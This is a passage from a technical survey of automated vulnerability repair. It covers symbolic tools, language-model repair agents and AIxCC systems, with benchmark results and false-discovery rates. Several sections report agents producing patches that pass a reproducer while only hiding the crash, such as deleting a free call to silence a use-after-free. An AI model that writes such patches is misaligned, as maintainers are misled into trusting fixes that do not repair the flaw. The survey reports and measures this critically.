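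In one GNU Binutils vulnerability, a loop runs while an offset is at most the section size minus 8. Both values are unsigned, so the subtraction wraps to a huge number if the section is smaller than eight bytes, and the loop reads past the buffer. After ordinary fuzzing, 23 conditions fitted the examples, but none was right. One compared the section size with an unrelated count from the file header. VulnFix refuted that condition by setting both to 32, after which the program ran safely. After three rounds of such changes, only `size >= 8` was left, which matches the developers' check.

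VulnFix produced correct patches for 19 of the 39 vulnerabilities. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the changes in memory with ordinary fuzzing by AFL, the number fell to six. However, they gave VulnFix the location of the developers' fix, which removed one of the hardest parts of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also graded patches more generously than Gao, Wang and colleagues had for ExtractFix. In one libtiff vulnerability, CVE-2017-7601, the program shifts a number left by a bit count taken from the file, and the result overflows when the count exceeds 62. The developers rejected any count above 16, the limit in the file format's specification. ExtractFix and VulnFix both set the limit at 62. Gao, Wang and colleagues classed this patch as merely plausible because it differed from the developers' fix, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted it as "correct (not equivalent)". Six of VulnFix's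 19 correct patches are in that category, so it would have 13 by the stricter standard.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Senx, a 2019 tool that builds patches from human-specified safety properties, and it repaired four of the 39. According to Gao, Wang and colleagues, Senx usually disables the crash with a simple `if` at or near the crash line. The later tool CrashRepair combines ideas from ExtractFix and CPR. *ContraFix* (2026) describes CrashRepair as inferring crash-free specifications through concolic execution.

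### What the guarantee covered

The ExtractFix developers write on the project page that a patch is "guaranteed to avoid repeating the original crash" for all inputs. This is much stronger than anything a replay can show, but it depends on the extracted constraint being correct and the symbolic execution covering every path from the edit to the crash. ExtractFix failed to extract a correct constraint for 13 of the 56 vulnerabilities. It also caps the number of loop iterations, because a loop can create an unlimited number of paths, and Gao, Wang and colleagues attribute some of their incorrect patches to missed paths.

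The guarantee also covers only one crash. It does not rule out a different error elsewhere or protect the program's intended behaviour. A crash-free constraint can address all of *I*_bug for that crash while leaving *I*_correct unprotected.

VulnFix's condition fits the states the tool has sampled, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it is correct. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) is therefore too generous to VulnFix when it credits ExtractFix, VulnFix and similar tools with "strong correctness guarantees".

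The methods covered few types of bug because each type needed a condition that a solver could handle. ExtractFix has no template for use-after-free or double-free bugs. The condition that a block must still be allocated is easy to state, but the repair often involves moving a `free` or changing which part of the program owns the memory, and changing a comparison can't do either.

The edits had to be small for a similar reason. ExtractFix can change a condition or the right-hand side of an assignment, or add a guard. It adds an early return only if the other edits fail, and takes the error-handling code from Talos, a 2016 tool. It once changed two loop conditions together to repair a libjpeg overflow. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury tested Fix2Fit only on one-line fixes because longer ones would greatly enlarge the search. VulnFix couldn't repair nine of the 39 VulnLoc vulnerabilities because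 their fixes needed more than a new condition or required a variable that the program didn't have. The edits also tended to be near the crash. In ExtractFix's evaluation, the average distance was about six lines and the longest was 47.

These limits made the proof possible. ExtractFix leaves one or two expressions unknown and holds the rest of the program fixed, so a solver can reason about every value the unknown might take. A language model may rewrite a whole function, change a variable's type or delete the line where the program crashed. A system could check the patch against the original constraint, but the variables in that constraint may no longer exist, and a larger edit usually means more paths to explore. The same 2024 paper notes that these methods often struggle with large codebases even when the edits are small. Replaying the reproducer takes little compute and works for any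 patch that compiles, so it became the usual check for model-written patches, although it does not provide a proof.

Some later systems use the constraint only as advice. VulDebugger, the tool in *Agent That Debugs* (2025), simplifies ExtractFix's constraint, translates it into English and asks the model to use it to work out what the program's state should be at each point. This may help the model find the flaw, but the patch does not have to satisfy the constraint. ContraFix gives its model a repair condition inferred from crashing and passing runs, which is closer to VulnFix's approach. CodeMechanic later returned to constrained guards. A model that writes patches freely can move a `free` or add a field to record a buffer's length, which ExtractFix, Fix2Fit, CPR and VulnFix could not do.

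## Language models in the loop, 2021–2026: from prompts to agents

A language model can write almost any edit, but it needs the relevant code as input, and a sanitizer report names only a few functions in a program that may have thousands. Repair systems built since 2021 differ mainly in how they find that code, what they let the model do with it, and what they do after a patch fails.

### From one prompt to an agent

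Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, asked whether existing models could repair security bugs without training for the task. The model received the code around the bug and wrote a replacement for it. A script then replayed the reproducer and ran functional tests, which check the program's ordinary behaviour. The method took the location of the edit from the developers' own fix.

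In 2024 Google published *AI-powered patching*, a technical report by Jan Keller and Jan Nowakowski on using language models to fix bugs that sanitizers had found.

In a loop like Pearce's, a script decides the order of steps and the model only writes the patch, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024) believe their *RepairAgent* was the first autonomous agent for program repair. Its model has tools for reading code, collecting fragments that might be useful in a fix, and testing a patch. The model chooses among them based on what it has learned so far, within limits set by a finite-state machine (a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them).

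Google's researchers later tried a deliberately minimal agent, Passerine, on bugs from the company's internal tracker, running it 20 times on each bug. According to *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), at least one run produced a plausible patch for 73% of the bugs that automated tools had reported and 25.6% of those that people had reported. At least one patch matched the developers' fix in meaning for 43% and 17.9% of these bugs, respectively. Even these lower figures somewhat overstate how well the agent works, because someone still has to find the valid patch among the 20 attempts, and a loop that stops at the first plausible patch may never reach it.

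Three systems applied these methods to sanitizer crashes in large C and C++ programs. *Logs In, Patches Out* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) introduced San2Patch, which follows a fixed series of prompts. The other two systems are agents. *PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatchAgent, and *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeRover-S.

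| System | Vulnerabilities | Model | What a patch had to pass | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San2Patch | 39 from VulnLoc | GPT-4o | Reproducer and functional tests, with a manual review of passing patches | 31 (79.5%) |
| PatchAgent | 178 from OSS-Fuzz, Huntr and ExtractFix's benchmark | Five models, counting a success by any of them | Reproducer, leak check and functional tests | 164 (92.1%) |
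| CodeRover-S | 588 from ARVO | o3-mini | Reproducer | 359 (61.1%) |
| CodeRover-S | A random 30% of the same 588 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reproducer | 71.8% |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the systems. CodeRover-S has the weakest oracle and the lowest scores, but it was tested on a random sample of OSS-Fuzz bugs, while PatchAgent's developers chose cases for which they could assemble functional tests. The definitions of a plausible patch also differ. Zhang and colleagues require only that it compile and stop the known crash, whereas *A Case Study of LLM for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2024) also requires it to pass functional tests.

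### San2Patch: a tree of prompts

San2Patch works from the sanitizer log and the source code alone. It needs no symbolic execution and nobody has to tell it where to edit. A script leads the model through four stages:

1. Work out from the log what went wrong.
2. Choose where to fix it.
3. Choose a strategy for the fix.
4. Write the patch.

San2Patch supplies code along the way by parsing the source into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and retrieving the relevant parts.

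In tree-of-thought prompting, the model proposes several answers at each stage, and the system can follow more than one. In the earlier example, `table_size` returned `n` instead of `n + 1`, and `close_table` then wrote past the end of the block. One branch might patch the crash line to skip the write when `n` is too large. Another might change `len = n` to `len = n + 1`. If the model had to commit to one location and picked the crash line, it would never write the second patch, which is better. Both patches would pass the replay, though, so only the functional tests could show that the second is better.

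Kim and colleagues added such tests to VulnLoc, which did not come with them. In their comparison, San2Patch reached 79.5%, compared with 43% for ExtractFix and 51% for VulnFix, even though VulnFix had the location of the developers' fix. The tree-based methods also gave a higher proportion of functionally correct patches than a single chain of reasoning or a plain prompt. Removing the comprehension stage or the strategy stage lowered performance, and stronger models raised it. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) takes the result to mean that structured prompting over a sanitizer log can replace heavy program analysis.

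VulnLoc is a weak basis for such a general claim. It has only 39 vulnerabilities, and their fixes were public years before GPT-4o, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Kim and colleagues therefore collected 27 newer vulnerabilities. San2Patch repaired 63% of them, at $0.48 per attempt and in under nine minutes per patch. Memorisation would explain the drop from 79.5% on VulnLoc, but the newer bugs may also be harder, and it is difficult to tell with only 27 cases.

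### CodeRover-S: following the reproducer through the program

Yuntong Zhang, who also led the work on VulnFix, and his colleagues built CodeRover-S by adapting AutoCodeRover, an agent that fixes bugs described in GitHub issues. A person reporting an issue usually explains what went wrong and mentions some of the components involved. A sanitizer report has an error type and a crash stack, so the agent has fewer places to start its search.

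A bug in the telephony server Kamailio shows the difficulty. The sanitizer reported a one-byte read past the end of a heap buffer in `q_memchr`, at the bottom of a series of parsing functions. The developers changed `skip_name`, which was not on the crash stack. It contained these two lines:

```c
_s->s = last_wsp;
_s->len -= last_wsp - _s->s + 1;
```

The code is supposed to move the start of a string forward and shorten its recorded length to match. But after the first line runs, `last_wsp` and `_s->s` are equal, so the second line always subtracts just one. The recorded length can then extend past the end of the buffer. The developers swapped the two lines and extended the condition around them.

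CodeRover-S finds functions like `skip_name` by running the reproducer on a build with a hook at the start and end of every function. The hooks record which function called which. It then adds to the sanitizer report the functions that ran but are missing from the crash stack, as further places to look. The 2024 version, described in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, left out standard-library calls and listed the functions nearest the crash first.

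With this longer report, the model searches the code by function or class name until it judges that it has enough context, then lists the suspected functions. A separate step writes the patch. Its prompt lists the variables available in each of those functions, with their types, because the model may otherwise use a field that a structure doesn't have, which would stop the patch from compiling.

CodeRover-S next replays the reproducer. If the program still crashes, the model can revise the patch or go back to searching. Before each new search, CodeRover-S gives the model a summary of the files, functions and patches it has already tried and prompts it to look elsewhere. The system allows three such iterations and stops at the first patch that prevents the crash. If none does, it returns the most promising failed patch. It does not run regression tests.

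Using the same model, CodeRover-S stopped the crash in 359 of the 588 ARVO vulnerabilities, and Agentless, a general repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, stopped it in 229. VulMaster, a smaller model fine-tuned on past vulnerability fixes, stopped only one crash, by deleting a function call. Earlier evaluations of tools like VulMaster had often given them the exact location of the bug and scored their patches by textual similarity to the developers' fix. The 2024 paper found that programs could still crash on the reproducer after receiving patches with high similarity scores.

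That paper also shows that uses of freed memory were among the hardest bugs to repair. With GPT-4o, CodeRover-S stopped the crash for about 52% of the same number of ARVO vulnerabilities overall, but for 90% of out-of-bounds reads and 35% of uses of freed memory. ExtractFix had no template for that last bug type.

Zhang and colleagues inspected 88 plausible patches from the Gemini run and judged 40 of them correct, a false discovery rate of 55%. If that rate held across the whole sample, CodeRover-S correctly repaired about a third of the vulnerabilities, not 72%. Some of the incorrect patches handled only the reproducer's case and missed related ones, such as an all-whitespace string. Others changed program logic unrelated to the flaw. Only 13 of the 40 correct patches were equivalent to the developers' fixes. In the other 27 cases, the agent typically repaired the flaw directly, whereas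 the developers had rejected the bad input earlier. A grader that required equivalence would therefore have marked two-thirds of the correct patches wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then tried 45 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had disclosed between January and April 2025 and that nobody had yet fixed, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes. CodeRover-S stopped the crash in 33 cases (73%), close to its benchmark result. After manual inspection, the team considered 12 of the 33 patches correct. Developers had meanwhile fixed three of those bugs, so the team submitted the other nine patches and disclosed that an agent had written them. Maintainers merged five, in Assimp, Fluent Bit, LibTIFF and ReadStat. Two more were superseded by other people's fixes, and the last two went to projects that were not actively maintained.

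The five merged patches are better evidence than any replay, since someone who knew the code accepted them. But maintainers saw only patches that had passed a manual review. Without it, they would have received 21 incorrect patches along with the 12 correct ones.

The team also tested whether another language model could filter the patches. It gave each model the sanitizer report, the patch, the modified files and the code around the crash stack. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all 12 correct patches, but also 9 of the 21 incorrect ones. GPT-5, at medium reasoning, accepted 7 correct and 6 incorrect patches. Filtering with Sonnet 4 first would therefore have reduced the patches left for reviewers from 33 to 21 without losing a correct one, but nearly half of those left would still have been incorrect.

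### PatchAgent: a verifier and some clerical help

PatchAgent gives its model a cleaned-up sanitizer report and three tools. `viewcode` displays a range of lines, `find_definition` locates the definition of a symbol, and `validate` submits a patch for testing. The lookups go through a language server, the kind of program behind the "go to definition" command in code editors.

PatchAgent's verifier compiles the patch, replays the reproducer and runs the project's functional tests. Yu and colleagues also added a check for new memory leaks, because models sometimes "fixed" a use-after-free by deleting the call that frees the memory, as some search-based tools had done a decade earlier. When a patch fails, the model receives the reason and can revise the patch or read more code. When a round uses up its budget, PatchAgent clears the conversation and starts another. It stops when a patch passes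 every check or the total budget runs out.

Yu and colleagues first tried a bare agent that had the same tools as PatchAgent but none of its other parts. One test case was a bug in wasm3, a WebAssembly interpreter. The function `GetOpInfo` uses an instruction code as an index into the table `c_operations` and returns a pointer to the entry, without checking that the index is in range. The program crashes later, when the caller uses the pointer. `GetOpInfo` isn't on the crash stack, but the sanitizer report places the bad address just after `c_operations`.

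The bare agent asked for three lines of code around the crash, saw that the pointer came from `GetOpInfo`, and stopped there. It guessed at a range check in the caller, which failed validation, and restarting it produced similar patches. A human expert instead read `GetOpInfo`, noticed `c_operations` in both the function and the report, and put the check before the table access. (The expert's patch, as the paper prints it, compares the index with `sizeof(c_operations)`. In C that is the table's size in bytes, so the limit is far too high. It should be the number of entries.)

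PatchAgent adds four parts to the bare agent to address the weaknesses that Yu and colleagues saw in it. To measure what each part contributes, they switched the parts off one at a time and ran GPT-4o on 75 of the vulnerabilities. In the table, temporal errors are uses of freed memory, double frees and invalid frees.

| Part switched off | What it does | All repairs | Temporal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
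| None | | 77.3% | 63.6% |
| Counterexample feedback | Shows the model patches that failed in earlier rounds and tells it not to write similar ones | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Report purification | Removes memory addresses and shadow bytes from the report, explains the technical terms and suggests kinds of repair | 64.0% | 27.3% |
| Chain compression | Carries out obvious follow-up lookups without waiting for the model to ask | 62.7% | 36.4% |
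| Auto correction | Widens narrow requests for code, and corrects wrong symbol positions and patch line numbers | 38.7% | 9.1% |

Auto correction mattered most in PatchAgent, although it fixes line numbers in the model's patches and doesn't help the model understand the bug. A patch in the usual format gives the line numbers of each change, and the models often got these wrong. PatchAgent compares the unchanged lines in the patch with the file, finds the closest match and corrects the numbers. Without this step, GPT-4o struggled to produce a patch that the verifier could apply.

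Chain compression would have helped with wasm3. After the model views the crash line, PatchAgent looks up the pointer's definition and also fetches `GetOpInfo`, which the definition depends on. In one of the paper's examples, this replaces four exchanges with one, so the model has fewer chances to stop early.

Counterexample feedback has a smaller effect, but a bug in GPAC, a multimedia framework, shows it clearly. The program copies a text field that may be null. The model's first two patches used different syntax, but both stored a null pointer when the field was null. Both were wrong because other code computes the stored string's length without checking for null. Given the failed attempts, the model stored an empty string instead. The feedback can only steer the model away from patches that the verifier rejects.

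The ablation is small. The percentages imply that only 11 of the 75 bugs were temporal errors, and that the system repaired four fewer of them without report purification. The paper's category figures also differ slightly from its totals. They imply 56 repairs for the full system, but the reported 77.3% corresponds to 58. The order of the four parts is the same with either set of figures.

The 92.1% repair rate combines the results of five models, which together repaired 164 of the 178 vulnerabilities. The best single model, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 151 (84.8%), and GPT-4o repaired 139. To reach 164, a user would have to run all five models on every bug, at about $6 per bug, and accept a patch from whichever succeeded. Combining models helped most with temporal errors, where Claude 3 Opus repaired 14 of 23 and the five models together repaired 20.

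The models wrote 33,336 patches that failed. About 45% had syntax errors and 49% failed the security test. The remaining 6%, roughly 1,900 patches, passed the security test but failed a functional test. A loop that only replayed the reproducer would have returned these patches as repairs.

ExtractFix's developers had not run functional tests, so Yu and colleagues ran the same tests on its patches for 28 vulnerabilities. Sixteen patches passed, seven did not fix the bug, and five fixed the bug but broke something else. PatchAgent passed on all 28. Pearce's zero-shot method had results for 11 of the 28 and had passed on eight. In a separate test, PatchAgent repaired eight of ten vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended.

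Yu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their verifier. They cite earlier work in which about 5% of human-written security patches for the Linux kernel did not fully remove the flaw, and they note that projects often add or change tests along with a fix, which suggests the older tests were not enough. Other researchers have since re-tested patches from San2Patch and PatchAgent with maintainer tests. Some of PatchAgent's developers rebuilt parts of it for a team that reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated bug-finding and repair.

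### How much the surrounding system adds

As models improve, a general coding agent may need less of this help, as an ablation by Zhang and colleagues suggests. They removed the call graph, the type information and the feedback between iterations, which left something close to the original AutoCodeRover. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of plausible patches fell from 71.8% to 66.7%. Keeping every feature but replacing Gemini with o3-mini, released five months earlier, lowered the share to 61.6%, twice as large a drop.

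The call graph alone accounted for 1.7 percentage points, or about three bugs in a sample of that size. It made the agent more likely to produce a patch, but not noticeably more likely to produce a good one. Type information and feedback helped more, partly by reducing the share of patches that failed to compile from 5.1% to 2.8%.

PatchAgent's most useful part may have become outdated in the same way. The agent that Wang and colleagues describe in 2026 edits files by replacing text, so the model can't get line numbers wrong. It starts with the sanitizer report and the source of 20 functions that an earlier stage ranked as likely to matter, and it can explore the rest of the code with read-only tools. It stops at the first patch that compiles and passes both the replay and the existing tests, or after 150 turns. Most of the research effort goes into finding the root cause by ranking functions,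 and the repair loop is quite simple.

### Learning from earlier repairs

PatchAgent and CodeRover-S retain failed patches only while they work on one bug. EvoRepair, the system in *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), applies lessons from earlier bugs to later ones. It runs on top of an ordinary coding agent, which works in a container with the vulnerable program and has a limited budget for each attempt.

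Before each attempt, EvoRepair searches a store of past experience for entries relevant to the current vulnerability and adds them to the agent's prompt. After the attempt, it condenses the record into a short reusable lesson, scores the lesson for quality and generality, and stores it. Once the agent has tried all the vulnerabilities, it returns to those it hasn't fixed, with a larger store. The process ends when another pass brings few new repairs.

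This gives the hard cases several attempts, so a fair comparison would give a single-pass agent the same total budget. Also, if passing the reproducer is enough to count as a fix, a guard that only hides the crash can enter the store as a successful technique, and the agent will then see it as advice on the next bug. Scoring lessons for quality could catch some of these, but only if the scorer can recognise a bad patch that passed. Zhang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 often failed to do this.

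### Contrasting runs, and what SEC-bench accepts

ContraFix infers its repair condition by comparing crashing runs with passing ones. Its developers tested it on SEC-bench, where a patch needs only to compile and prevent the crash when the reproducer is rerun, and then checked the results by hand.

*ContraFix* reports that only 16 vulnerabilities ended without a patch the benchmark accepted, but that 77 of the accepted patches were not semantically correct. Of those, 44 were incomplete or blocked only the known exploit, and 33 damaged the program's intended behaviour.

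Two cases from GPAC show that ContraFix can produce an incomplete patch even with evidence from several runs. In one, ContraFix traced a problem with the lifetime of a command buffer, but GPAC's developers had fixed an earlier step that should have undone a partial change when parsing failed. In the other, ContraFix protected the function where the crash occurred, and ContraFix's developers concluded that it should also have searched for other functions that update the same fields.

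The patches that damage behaviour have a different cause. To block one malicious input, ContraFix added a check that rejected any input whose three fields were not all on the current line. Its developers concluded that a repair system needs valid inputs close to the boundary as well as malicious ones. Comparing crashing and passing runs will not reveal that such a check rejects valid inputs unless at least one passing run spreads its fields over two lines.

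## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025: patches scored by machine

PatchAgent and CodeRover-S were tested on cases their own developers chose, against criteria those developers set. Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which the organisers chose the test cases, set the criteria for patches and scored the results. Each team entered a "cyber reasoning system", a program that had to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and patch them without human help.

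Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal. According to DARPA (2024), their systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them. Seven teams went on to the 2025 final. The fullest account of the final is *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of the contest that shares its short title with the 2025 repair survey mentioned earlier. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored challenges came from 24 projects and contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA first announced 70 but later withdrew that figure. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, basing them loosely on old bugs, so that a model could not just recall the developers' fix.

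### How a patch earned points

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a paper on one of the finalists' systems, reports that a valid patch was worth six points and a reproducer two, and that both values fell to half by the deadline. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether a static-analysis alert was real. They could bundle findings from the same vulnerability, gaining up to seven points if the links were right and losing up to seven if any was wrong.

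The test for a patch became stricter. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes draft rules under which a patched program had to trigger no sanitizer reports and keep its expected functionality, with a small bonus if the patch passed a code linter. In the semifinal, a team also needed its own reproducer before it could earn points for a patch. The organisers dropped that requirement in the final and instead ran every patch against the reproducers from all the teams.

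Each team therefore supplied variant inputs for grading the others' patches. Trail of Bits, the security company behind one of the finalists, wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that it expected this to favour root-cause fixes over filters for a single crashing input. It also gave teams a reason to attack one another's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a rival's reproducer could get past a patch and lower the accuracy of the team that submitted it.

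The organisers also checked that the program still worked. Teams could run each project's own tests, but the final security tests were hidden from them (Shen, Li and colleagues, *PATCHBENCH*, 2026). A patch that stopped the crash and passed functional tests also had to be semantically correct, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patcher. The organisers read patches by hand before awarding points.

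They then multiplied a team's total on each challenge by an accuracy factor. If *r* is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were correct, the figures in *SoK* fit the formula

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6% of its points, and at 40% about 13%.

This penalty is mild. Suppose a team has one correct reproducer, worth two points, and a patch it doesn't trust. Ignoring the time decay, a correct patch would add six points, while a wrong one would reduce *r* to one-half and lose the team an eighth of a point. The patch is therefore worth submitting if it has more than about a 2% chance of being right. Bundling it with the reproducer would be riskier, and seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because of a bad patch. The penalty also grew with repeated wrong guesses on the same challenge. Still, a team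 had little reason to hold back one doubtful patch, and it had a reason to hurry because scores decayed over time.

### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

All seven systems rebuilt the program and replayed at least one reproducer before accepting a patch, and six also ran the project's tests. The top three organised the work around that loop in quite different ways. The patch counts in this table exclude duplicates.

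| System | Team | Patching agents | Patches scored | Correct | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 8, working independently | 37 | 31 (84%) | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 4, in sequence | 24 | 19 (79%) | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 3, one of them a helper for reading code | 63 | 20 (32%) | 210.7 |

Team Atlanta first tried to build a single agent for every kind of bug, but it became brittle as they added cases. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes its replacement. The team's system, Atlantis, ran ten instances of eight agents, six built by the team and two open-source, across four machines. Each machine ran its agents one after another and stopped at the first patch that worked. A central machine then revalidated the patch with the organisers' unmodified scripts, in case an agent's faster checks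 had missed something. Atlantis replayed one reproducer during repair and all the known ones before submission.

The team queued its agents so that those that had rarely produced plausible but wrong patches in its own trials went early, which made a machine less likely to stop at a bad patch. Having the agents vote was not an option, because two correct patches may look nothing alike. The team also instructed one agent, in its prompt, not to change the tests or the fuzzing code, and not to remove functionality unless the code was malicious. That exception was useful because the organisers had planted a few backdoors, and the correct patch was to delete them.

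Running several agents produced plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, compared with 29 for the best single agent, MultiRetrieval, according to the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025). On one nginx challenge in the semifinal, 5 of 20 patches from an off-the-shelf agent compiled. When the team added two missing type definitions to the prompt, 18 of 20 did. The team later trained a small model to find missing code like this.

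Buttercup divides each repair among four agents. The first analyses the root cause, the second picks a strategy, the third writes the patch, and the fourth studies any failure and suggests a correction. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed a mid-tier model is good enough if the task is broken down well. Buttercup tests each patch against up to 15 reproducers per sanitizer. Whenever a new reproducer arrives, Buttercup finds the smallest set of patches that prevents the crashes from all known reproducers, then submits any patches in that set that it hasn't already sent.

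Choosing patches by how many reproducers they stop should favour more complete fixes. It can also favour a patch that disables a whole feature.

RoboDuck gives its models the most freedom. Its main patching agent explores and edits code in a loop, and sends questions about the source code to a second agent. RoboDuck checks each patch against every known reproducer. It can also patch a suspected vulnerability without a reproducer. Before submitting such a patch, it waits at least 45 minutes and considers how well its other patches have done. Unlike Atlantis and Buttercup, it does not calculate a minimal set of patches.

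### What the scores measured

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, or 68%. According to the AIxCC results presentation, patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each successful submission of any kind cost about $152.

The ranking reflects patching ability less than one might expect. *SoK* attributes most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring, likely because of a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Even Atlantis missed a Wireshark patch that one of its agents could produce in the laboratory, because the build took most of the 30 minutes Atlantis allowed for each vulnerability.

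RoboDuck had more points than Buttercup before the accuracy penalty, but only 20 of its 63 scored patches were correct. The penalty dropped it to third place, 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Most of the incorrect patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, got all 11 of its scored patches right. It kept every passing candidate, ranked them by the number of reproducers they stopped, and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. *SoK* notes that the more accurate systems tended to use several reproducers, fuzzing after the patch, or a model's review of its own work. It's hard to attribute their accuracy to any one of these checks, because the seven systems differed in almost everything. RoboDuck replayed every known reproducer, yet two-thirds of its patches were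 wrong. Artiphishell's 11 patches are too few to show much about whether five minutes of fuzzing helps.

There was also some evidence that patches fixed more than the reproducer required. The organisers had planted five buffer overflows in one long JSON-parsing function in shadowsocks. Three systems fixed overflows there for which they had no reproducer, although two of the three could not start a patch without one. Given one overflow to fix, their models identified and fixed the rest from the shared pattern.

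### Wrong patches that passed

A failure in the contest could come from a full disk rather than a bad patch, so *SoK* reran the patching under laboratory conditions. It tested two agents, Atlantis's MultiRetrieval and Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code, both with a Claude 3.7 Sonnet model that predated the challenges. For each of the 63 vulnerabilities, each agent received the true reproducer, the sanitizer report and the crash stack, and had three runs with up to three patches per run.

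A script built each patched program, replayed the reproducer and ran the functional tests. Two security experts then judged whether each surviving patch was semantically correct, which took about one person-week per agent. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing results (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). These percentages are the automated checks' false discovery rates, with expert judgement as the stronger oracle. The experts were members of Team Atlanta, which also developed MultiRetrieval, but they rejected a larger share of its patches than of Claude Code's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

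One rejected patch, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of the picture, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used to convert each pixel there. A patch for Apache Commons Compress stopped an archive from writing outside its directory by rewriting relative links as absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they led. The functional tests covered neither behaviour.

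Shen and colleagues report that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were semantically incorrect despite passing every automatic check. The 38% is the laboratory result above. The 16% comes from the contest, where 6 of Atlantis's 37 scored patches were wrong. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a contest patch could lose its points by failing a test as well as by failing inspection.

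*ATLANTIS* gives a different breakdown. The system submitted 48 patches. Six failed tests and 42 passed, and the organisers credited 31 of the 42 after reading them. If the six failures are the six wrong patches in *SoK*'s count, the 16% measures failed tests, not semantic errors. The 11 patches that passed but earned nothing would then be a mix of duplicates and wrong patches, so up to 26% of the patches that passed could be wrong. The organisers did not disclose their detailed findings, so Team Atlanta could not tell which patches had scored. The 38% is better supported, though it describes an agent from 2025.

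Newer agents do better on the same vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta ran ten combinations of agent and model for *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) and read all 630 resulting patches. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code the year before. The newer agents had only one run each, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. About 20% of the best combinations' passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Some verdicts were debatable, and the reviewers could not agree in four cases.

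The team then collected passing patches from several agents and asked another model to pick the one most likely to be correct, rather than taking the first one that passed. The selector was given only the patches and the fact that they had passed. It matched or beat the best single agent in the group, and choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten. The team's explanation is that a patch that merely hides the crash is easier to spot next to one that doesn't.

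### Against general coding agents

By 2026 the specialised systems had fallen behind. Shen and colleagues ran Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck on 213 C and C++ tasks alongside eight general-purpose configurations, and graded the patches with variant inputs, output comparisons and unit tests. They chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the crash stack, so a system could not locate the fix just by reading the sanitizer report. All three specialised systems used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Atlantis also used Claude Opus 4.8.

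| System | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

The last column follows from the other two. OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 58.2% with the model that Codex used, and Claude Code solved 56.8% with Opus 4.8.

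Atlantis lost despite having a larger budget. Every other system was limited to $5 per task, but Atlantis runs on four machines that don't share a budget, so Shen and colleagues allowed $5 for each, or $20 in total. They warn against comparing it directly with the other systems. The extra money may not have helped much, since raising Codex's limit to $25 only increased its score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

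Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's deficit to its age. Its agents date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and several follow fixed procedures that made up for those models' poor planning. One agent, Martian, may change only one function in each patch. Another, MultiRetrieval, rewrites its entire set of changes from a template on every attempt. A newer model could plan its own search, but these rules restrict what it can explore and use up its budget on repeated text.

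Buttercup and RoboDuck more often failed to produce a patch. On 23.5% of the tasks, Buttercup's retrieval component could not find the relevant code, and the run ended without a patch. That would account for most of the 27.7% of tasks on which Buttercup did not stop the original crash. RoboDuck quits whenever it fails to apply a patch and has no earlier one on record, and it also lets the model give up when its confidence is low. Giving up can make sense in a contest that penalises wrong answers, but it only lowers the score on a benchmark with no such penalty.

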